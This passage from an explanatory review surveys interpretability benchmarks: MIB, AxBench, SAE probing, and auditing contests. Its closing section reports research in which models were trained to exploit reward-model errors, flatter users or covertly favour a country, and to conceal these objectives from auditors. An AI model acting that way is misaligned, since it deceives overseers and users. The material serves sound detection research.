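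These models are still very simple. Each performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test SAEs. The Mary-and-John model has 24 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small, and each step of its circuit has its own layer. In GPT-2 small, the same task involves 26 heads, some of them backups, and this kind of redundancy is one of the main reasons real circuits are hard to find.

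Most benchmarks of this kind also score only whether a method finds the right circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's components do. Other researchers plant a known behaviour in a model, such as a form of misconduct, so an explanation can be checked against that behaviour but not against a known circuit.

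### Networks that have learned nothing

The correct answer is also known for a network with random weights, because the network has not learned anything. If a method finds an elaborate mechanism in such a network, that finding is false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance results. According to the paper, researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from saliency maps, probes and SAEs, and also from methods that intervene on the network, such as circuit discovery and causal abstraction, which matches the steps inside a network to those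 of an algorithm.

The proposed safeguard is to run the same method on *B* randomised copies of the network and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

If a trained network beats all 20 randomised copies, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Some familiar probing results look weaker under this test. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers.

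A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. Much of what a probe needs to identify a part of speech is already in the token's own vector and survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, Alain and Bengio's untrained layers made handwritten digits easier to classify. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model. The token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Comparing a probe's results with those from random layers, instead of with guessing, shows what training added without attributing all of this information to the trained layers.

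Random networks can help keep a meaningless method from scoring well in a head-to-head test, but a method that passes this check may still have found the wrong mechanism in a trained network.

### Scoring circuits in ordinary models

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB mainly for ordinary models, which have no known correct explanation to check against, so they score explanations by what happens when someone intervenes on the model. MIB has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model stores a particular variable.

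Both tracks use the same four tasks and run them on GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which range from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. Two of the tasks were already popular among mechanistic researchers: sentences about Mary and John, and sums with numbers of up to two digits. Mueller and colleagues added school science questions and simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object because hardly anybody had studied them, so existing methods were unlikely to be tuned to them. They also held back a private test set for each task. The one for the Mary-and-John task contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

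To enter the circuit track, a researcher submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, or a score for each connection from which the organisers can build them. The organisers keep the circuit as it is and set everything outside it to the values from a counterfactual prompt, such as the one in which Mary gives John the apple. Faithfulness is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

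Here *m* is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer, *C* is the circuit, *N* is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit. With the empty circuit, the model gives the same output as it would for the counterfactual prompt. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the whole model, −3.5 for the empty circuit and 2.1 for *C*, the faithfulness of *C* is 5.6/7, or 0.8.

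Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the components that help the model to do a task, while others wanted every component that affects its answer, including those that make it worse. MIB has a metric for each purpose. With *k* for the share of the connections in a circuit, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

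CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

with *k* running from 0 to 1. A high CPR is good, and a CMD of 0 is perfect.

Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 until they include half of the connections, and 1 from then on. Method B's circuits leave out heads that work against the right answer, so the logit difference reaches 7.7 and their faithfulness is 11.2/7, or 1.6, until they include half of the connections. After that it is also 1. The scores are then

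A: CPR = ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1 = 0.9 and CMD = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1

B: CPR = ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1 = 1.3 and CMD = ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.3

B's circuits do the task better than the model does, so B scores better on CPR, but A scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the model than B's do.

Mueller and colleagues found that a version of attribution patching did best on average, on both metrics, of the methods they tested, which suggests that the metrics often agree. Attribution patching uses the model's gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once instead of running each one.

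But neither metric can show that a circuit is the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Each node reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly when the other is set to 0, so a circuit containing either node alone is fully faithful, as is the circuit containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because it rules out the complete mechanism and leaves a tie between its two halves. A further intervention can break the tie. If the input is 0 and the first node is set to 1, the network outputs 1, which an explanation based only on the second node cannot predict. In a large model, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

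As a check, Mueller and colleagues added a fifth model to the circuit track, trained in the style of InterpBench to contain a known Mary-and-John circuit. They scored each method by how often it ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. Patching every connection separately, which had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John sentences, scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 that random rankings scored.

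This may mean that a circuit can imitate a model well without being the one the model uses, or that one small artificial model is a poor guide to GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the method did worse because it was too slow to run on as many examples and because it judges each connection in isolation. One model isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but the result is a reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as a substitute for a known answer.

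### Finding where a model stores a variable

The other track starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm that a model follows. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one, as children learn to do at school. A method has to find the part of an activation that records whether there is a one to carry, and an interchange intervention then tests its answer:

1. Take 17 + 25, where the sum of the last digits requires a carry, and 30 + 47, where it does not.
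2. In the algorithm, calculate 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0. The result is 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the model on 17 + 25, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from 30 + 47.
4. Check whether the model also answers 32.

The score is the share of such pairs for which the model and the algorithm agree. Every method did badly on addition. None beat chance on Gemma 2, and the best result on Llama 3.1, at its most favourable layer, was 66%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form these methods cannot find. A low score can therefore mean that the method is bad or that the hypothesis is wrong, and nobody can tell which without an answer key.

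Factual knowledge is an easier case. This track's fifth task, taken from a benchmark called RAVEL, tests whether a method can separate a city's country, continent and language. Suppose a researcher takes the part of the activation for Paris that supposedly holds its continent and replaces it with the same part of the activation for Tokyo. The model should then complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but still give French as the language. Half of the prompts test the replaced attribute and half test another, so a method that changes every attribute fails on many of them.

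Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which had the largest effects in CausalGym, trains new directions on feedback from the interventions. The other methods start with fixed units, such as individual neurons or the features of a published SAE, and use the same feedback only to learn which units to replace. The table gives the percentage of interventions that had the expected result, averaged over the layers of Gemma 2. The last two columns are for the questions about colours, where the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter.

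| What the intervention replaces | Continent | Country | Language | Answer's position | Answer's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75 | 57 | 63 | 79 | 95 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 50 | 53 | 56 | 89 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 48 | 52 | 48 | 76 |
| The whole activation | 48 | 49 | 46 | 43 | 62 |

DAS did best on all five variables, but it also used the feedback more, because it could build its units to fit the task. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, because both were fixed in advance and the researchers selected from them in the same way. Researchers train SAEs because individual neurons are supposed to be poor units for understanding a model. Yet across all the tasks and models, SAE features beat neurons on only one variable, the continent in Gemma 2, by one percentage point.

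This part of MIB could also test the approaches against each other. It accepts any direction in an activation, so a researcher could enter a probe's weight vector or a DiffMean vector, but Mueller and colleagues included neither among their baselines.

### The BlackboxNLP competition

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into a contest. The call for entries, *Shared Task* (2025), appeared on 14 May and set a deadline of 1 August. Teams could enter for only some of the models and tasks, and the organisers scored the entries on the private test set. The contest closely resembled the common task method that DARPA used for speech recognition, but without a large grant for the winner.

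*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods in total. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and the fourth entered two in the variable track.

Even these numbers overstate how many separate groups took part. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors, eight of whom were also on the nine-member team that entered the variable track. Another team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, included two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, and four of its members had helped to create MIB. A fixed formula and a private test set leave little room for favouritism, but only two of the groups that entered had no part in creating the benchmark or organising the contest. The low turnout partly reflects what researchers gain from entering.

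The circuit track had no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores that several existing methods gave to each connection, and their best version had the highest CPR. On GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John sentences, its CPR was 2.43, against 2.30 for the best baseline. Nikankin's team removed connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others, and their method did especially well on CMD. CMD often left little room for improvement, since the best baselines were already within 0.03 of a perfect score on the Mary-and-John sentences in every model.

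The fourth team, led by Nicolò Brunello, traced whole paths from the input to the output. Their method did well on GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24, but scored only 0.35 on the same task in Qwen 2.5, where the two best baselines scored 1.63. Testing on GPT-2 small alone would have made the method look much better than it was.

The results are also incomplete. Mondorf and colleagues' best version has scores for only three of the 11 combinations of model and task, so it can't be compared directly with the other entries on most of them. Arad and colleagues suggest that teams may have run short of memory, time or access to processors, but did not compare how much computing each method needed. The contest therefore could not show whether a better score came from a better idea or from more computing.

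### Tools that can learn the answer themselves

Both entries in the variable track were extensions of DAS that allowed non-linear combinations of features during training. On RAVEL, they raised the average score for Llama 3.1 from 75 to about 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries, and from 63 to 72 for languages. They offered little or no improvement on some other tasks. On the addition task, the simpler of the two scored 53, compared with 54 for ordinary DAS.

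These gains revived Hewitt and Liang's worry about probes, that a flexible tool can learn the task on its own. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions can have the same problem, even though they test whether changing a model's activations changes its behaviour. The problem arises when the method can transform the activations without restriction.

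They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, some transformation will match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task, with a perfect score on interchange interventions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Another is that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it. A flexible enough transformation can then do the calculation itself, by identifying the inputs from their activations, working out the algorithm's answer, and inserting an activation that the network only has to turn into that answer.

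Experiments showed that such transformations can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first registers the order of the names. With non-linear transformations, the interventions gave the expected result 100% of the time in randomly initialised language models of every size tested. One of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible transformation scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training. With linear transformations, the score rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

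One safeguard is to test on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear transformation did badly, which suggests that it had memorised the names. MIB's private test set for this task also has new names, but nobody entered the task in the variable track.

Another safeguard is to allow only linear transformations, as ordinary DAS does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this, reporting that no large pretrained language model is known to store such a variable non-linearly. But smaller networks trained on artificial tasks do store some variables that way, and if a language model did the same with the carry in addition, a linear method would miss it. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose between a transformation too simple to find a variable and one flexible enough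 to find it even in a network that doesn't have it. They note that probing researchers never resolved the same question.

It is unclear how far this applies to the winning entries. Their non-linear parts operated only during training, and the simpler entry, which had less capacity to produce an answer that wasn't in the model, did about as well on most tasks. Arad and colleagues still call for more controls to show that the features belong to the model. Researchers could adapt CausalGym's control, which trained DAS to make models produce unrelated words such as "dog".

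### How researchers have used MIB since

The organisers left MIB's leaderboard open after the workshop, but researchers have also used the benchmark without independent scoring. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses MIB to score a circuit-finding method called RelP on Llama 3.1, with results for the other methods copied from the original MIB paper. RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and came second on the other two. This is much better than a comparison on tasks the researchers chose themselves, but they still ran the test and decided which metric to report.

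That decision still matters. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compared a new method with a recent rival, Matryoshka Attribution, on MIB's public test set. The new method scored better on CMD and the rival scored better on CPR. Most of the rival's lead came from circuits with a faithfulness above 1, which do the task better than the model they are supposed to explain.

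## The AxBench comparison of detection and steering

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which compared SAEs, prompting and fine-tuning with probes and DiffMean vectors, two methods that Mueller and colleagues later left out of MIB's baselines. Probes and DiffMean did best at detecting a named concept but poorly at steering towards it, while SAEs did poorly at both. Other researchers have since argued that the test understated how well SAEs perform.

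### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the automatic labels for GemmaScope's SAE features, sampling 500 labels for each of four layers (10 and 20 in Gemma 2 2B, 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B). Each concept therefore has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it, and AxBench uses that feature to compare SAEs with other methods.

The supervised methods learn each concept from the 144 synthetic examples described earlier. The detection test adds harder negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a harder negative might be a text about the card game bridge. Each method scores every token, and a text's score is its highest token score. Detection is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection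 gives 1.

The steering test works as follows for each concept:

1. Take ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests to chatbots. They usually have nothing to do with the concept.
2. Have the model answer them while steering it towards the concept at several strengths.
3. Have another language model give each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is.
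4. Combine the three ratings into their harmonic mean.
5. Choose the best strength on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

With *c*, *i* and *f* for the ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, the harmonic mean is

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, print some answers rated this way. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol replied "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score is 3 / (½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5. Asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China recommended the sights of Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings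 is 1.

### The rankings for the two tasks

The table gives averages over the four layers. SAE-A is a version of the SAE method in which Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature.

| Method | Labelled examples | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Used to build the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Used to build the direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
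| Prompting | Not used | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE-A | Used to choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE | Not used | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe is far better than the SAE feature at detection but worse at steering. DiffMean matches the probe at detection but scores more than twice as high at steering. Detection scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a steering method here.

Jørgensen and Hansen mention a likely reason when they explain which part of an SAE they steer with. A good detector has to cancel out noise as well as pick up the concept. Suppose an activation is (3 + *n*, *n*) when the concept is present and (*n*, *n*) when it is absent, where *n* is random noise. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise, so the direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. DiffMean gives (3, 0), which is a noisier detector, but adding it changes the activation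 exactly as the concept does. Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which the concept never does, and later layers may respond unhelpfully.

Prompting has by far the best steering score, and its lead grows with model size. It scored about 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, which implies an average of about 0.71 on the 2B model. DiffMean and SAEs each scored about the same on both models.

The best representation-based steering method was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented. It learns one direction by training on two objectives at once. The first is a probe's objective, to separate texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The second is to make example texts that contain the concept more probable when the direction is added to the model's activations. The amount added depends on how strongly the direction detects the concept. ReFT-r1 therefore learns from the model's output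 as well as its activations, as DAS did in CausalGym.

On Gemma 2 9B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.602 and 0.580. In concept-by-concept comparisons, ReFT-r1 beat the SAE feature 81.8% of the time, and DiffMean beat the SAE feature 58.7% of the time. ReFT-r1 ranks first among representation methods partly because Wu and colleagues class a related method, LoReFT, as fine-tuning. LoReFT also edits activations, and it scored 0.777 and 0.764 at the same two layers.

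### Parity of information

AxBench did not give every method the same evidence about the concept. Probes and DiffMean had labelled examples, and ReFT-r1 also had feedback on the model's output, but only an automatic label linked the SAE's feature to the concept. If that label was wrong, AxBench tested the feature on a concept it did not represent.

The SAEs also had an advantage. The test took its concepts from the labels of SAE features, so it included only concepts for which someone had already found a feature.

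For SAE-A, Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the feature with the best AUROC for each concept, whatever its automatic label. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to DiffMean. Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection therefore came from not knowing which feature to use. The steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

SAE features may be poor for steering, or SAE-A may select the wrong ones, because it uses the labels to choose features by how well they detect a concept rather than how well they steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the second explanation. It reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour does not give the best steering.

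The labelled examples may also have inflated the supervised methods' scores. Different models wrote the positive examples and the ordinary negatives, so a probe could score somewhat better by telling the two writers apart. The positive examples for a programming concept all answer programming instructions, but only 15% of the negatives do, so recognising code could also raise a probe's score. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a follow-up from the AxBench team, acknowledges confounding in how AxBench sampled its instructions and corrects for it in newer training data. The hard negatives make such shortcuts less useful, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both them and the positive examples.

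How much equal help matters depends on what the comparison is for. Researchers who want to find out whether SAEs contain good directions should give them the same help as their rivals. But a method's ability to work without labels matters very little to someone who needs to detect or steer one known concept, because that person can buy the labels. GPT-4o-mini's examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them would cost under one cent.

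Unequal information also can't explain why prompting did best at steering, since prompting used only a description of the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen, like Peng and colleagues, attribute the result to the models' training in following instructions, and suggest that this training may make prompting an unfair baseline. That possible unfairness matters when judging how well researchers understand a model's activations, but not when the only goal is to make the model mention something, such as a bridge.

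### Choosing features by their effects

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong features. It distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens. Automatic labels usually describe what activates a feature, so they give little information about the effect of amplifying it.

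One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, responds to the word "primary". Steering with it has no visible effect until the strength is so high that the model repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes words for hair, although those words don't activate it. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model completes "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

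Arad and colleagues look for output features by first projecting a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens the feature should promote most. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the feature. The output score is high if one of the 20 tokens becomes a probable continuation. Calculating the score requires one run of the model and no labelled examples, so the SAE method remains unsupervised.

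In a sample of features from every layer, high input scores mostly occurred in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features had both. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found a similar separation with a different method, using an AI agent to describe what activates each feature and what it promotes. Among features for which both descriptions were reliable, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. They give the example of a feature that responds to "cat" and promotes "cute".

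Arad and colleagues then filtered AxBench's pairs of concepts and features for Gemma 2 9B, dropping every feature with an output score below 0.1. The remaining features had an average steering score of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. On these figures, filtering about triples the SAEs' steering score and puts them ahead of ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

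Much of that improvement came from a higher starting score. When Arad and colleagues reran the SAE test without a filter, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, so the filter itself improved the score by 86% and 21%, respectively. They suggest that the higher starting score may come from different instructions or from the instability of language models as judges. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and also combined the ratings in a different order.

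AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's rule both answers score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, even though neither answer both included the concept and addressed the instruction. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's rule, and it raises the score most when answers fail in different ways.

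This makes the comparison with other methods unreliable, because Arad and colleagues copied the scores for DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and prompting from the original paper. At layer 31, their unfiltered SAE score of 0.387 is more than double DiffMean's published 0.158, although the two methods scored close to each other in Wu and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues, who rescored the filter on 500 AxBench pairs, got an unfiltered score of 0.140, close to the original results.

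The filter also limits the SAE average to concepts whose features passed, while ReFT-r1's average covers all 500 concepts at each layer. Because the filtered method gives no result for the rejected concepts, Liu and colleagues report its scores together with its coverage, the share of pairs the filter keeps. A fairer comparison would score every method on the retained concepts alone, or count each rejected concept as a failure for SAEs.

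Even so, the improvement over the unfiltered rerun is good evidence that Wu and colleagues' SAE scores understate what the best features can do. It also explains why SAE-A did not help, because a feature can detect a concept almost perfectly and still be an input feature.

### Replacing the labels

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the selection. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post and matched features to the tags they predicted best. They discarded rare tags, applied a loose version of Arad and colleagues' output score, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer, they held the chosen feature at a fixed value, which they picked separately for each feature using 20 answers at each value they tried.

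With this supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA's published AxBench score on several forums. They did not match prompting. The procedure also worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had held out from tuning. As a check, they steered with 100 randomly chosen features under their original automatic labels, and the results largely agreed with Wu and colleagues' low scores. The original finding therefore seems to hold for a typical feature with a typical label.

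Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. The features the procedure chose also steered better than random ones when both kept their automatic labels, so finding better features helped even without the new tags. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that features chosen only for what they detect controlled the output so well. This seems to conflict with the SAE-A result, since SAE-A also used labelled data to find good detectors. But SAE-A had to find a feature for every concept on the list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and drop the other tags.

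| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automatic SAE labels | The same labels | Tags that people gave their posts |
| SAE features scored | One for every concept | Those that passed the filter | The 50 best matches |
| Labelled data for SAEs | None, except in SAE-A | None | Tagged posts |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
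| Methods run in this setup | All | SAEs | SAEs and prompting |

The new concepts were also easier. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the tags, possibly because "baseball" is clearer to the model than a long automatic description. LoRA might have improved too, but they compared SAEs with LoRA's published score on the old concepts. Easier concepts do not explain all of the SAEs' gain, because SAEs also nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which they had not done with the automatic labels.

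Some errors by the judge worked against SAEs. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards Spain, it wrote a code comment in Spanish. When they steered one towards cavalry, it turned an ambiguous sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. The judge gave both outputs 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the AI judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another. The procedure also has limits beyond Gemma, because Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

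Both replies show that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench's average implies. But neither includes new runs of DiffMean or ReFT-r1, so they don't show that SAEs beat those methods on the same concepts under the same scoring. Prompting's first place is more secure, because even Arad and colleagues' best filtered score, calculated under the more generous rule, is about half of prompting's.

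### Detection with equal labels

For detection, two other studies from 2025 gave SAEs and ordinary probes the same labels. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets and found that adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options brought no gain on average. The practitioner chose among methods using validation data, so the researchers could not try many SAEs and report whichever did best on the test.

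The options already included five kinds of ordinary probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each. Their difficult tests used as few as two training examples, a class as rare as 5%, or wrong labels on up to half of the data. They chose these conditions because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be harder to mislead than one that can use every number in the activation.

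They also checked whether the SAE probe for "living room" did badly in French because it relied on irrelevant features, such as one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant of its eight features raised the AUROC by just 0.024, so the main problem was the relevant feature itself.

Kantamneni and colleagues write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising early results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win". That preference makes it less likely that they neglected the SAE side of the comparison.

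In the other study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott cited its result against SAEs. The team trained probes on 4,046 messages to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but the test set used different ones. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

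An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new messages. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training messages. A combination of about 20 features separated them properly but still did worse than the probe on the new messages. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues trained another linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations to see how much the lost information mattered. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar kinds of message and 0.048 lower on the new ones. The SAE's good average reconstruction had therefore hidden the loss of information that helped the probe detect harmful intent in new kinds of message. The researchers could not tell whether better SAEs would fix this or whether harmful intent combines too many concepts for any small set of features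 to capture.

These studies meet the condition that AxBench does not meet, and they support the same conclusion as its detection results. They are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

The DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but did not abandon them. It cited its own experiment, AxBench, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and other negative results. SAEs had already proved useful in the same project. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless messages seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only its harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the probes, so the SAEs probably contributed to the linear probe's better performance.

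## Audits of models with planted behaviours

AxBench named each concept before any method started work, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In an auditing contest, organisers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask people or AI agents to find it. Auditors answer with a plain description of the behaviour, which the organisers can check because they planted the behaviour. Researchers from any approach can therefore enter, whether they use an SAE, a steering vector or a conversation with the model.

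### Anthropic's blind auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest between four teams of researchers. The organisers had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high ratings from reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They first gave it documents about 52 invented errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and held back the other five to test whether it had learned the general objective. They also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour.

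The teams did not know any of this. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team had no training data. The investigation began open-ended. The organisers then told every team about one of the odd behaviours and asked them to find its cause and other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team without training data failed.

Between them, the teams chatted with the model, supplied the opening words of its replies, and inspected SAE features. Their breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. A researcher on the fastest team found this data in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the SAE features that became active.

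Anthropic then tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The search found the relevant documents equally well without access to the model's activations. It failed on a harder query, a recipe for a chocolate omelette, returning only other recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote that recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

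The SAEs therefore offered something the search did not, but the contest could not show how much this helps an audit. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the planted behaviour.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start over as often as needed. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

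The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using one of two methods. One method used only examples of suitable replies, while the other, called KTO, also used revealing replies as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of training, there are 56 models. The document-trained models revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage and about 2% after KTO.

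The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation and set its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one of these tools:

- **Black-box tools.** The agent can write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue raw text outside the chat format (text completion). It can also read conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor.
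- **Scaffolded black-box tools.** Another language model writes many varied prompts for prefilling, user sampling or text completion, and the agent gets all the results.
- **White-box tools.** These are two kinds of steering vector, SAE features, activation oracles and the logit lens. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into scores for the next token, as the model normally does only after its last layer.

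The agent submits ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens. It succeeds if a language model judges any guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and configuration, or 11,648 in all.

In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone and over 50% with the best tools, scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion. Their revised paper reports 35.5% for chat alone and 58.0% for the best black-box tool. Activation oracles were the best white-box tool in the original results. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best white-box score of 44%.

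These averages hide large differences between the models. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models without KTO, but only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with it. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

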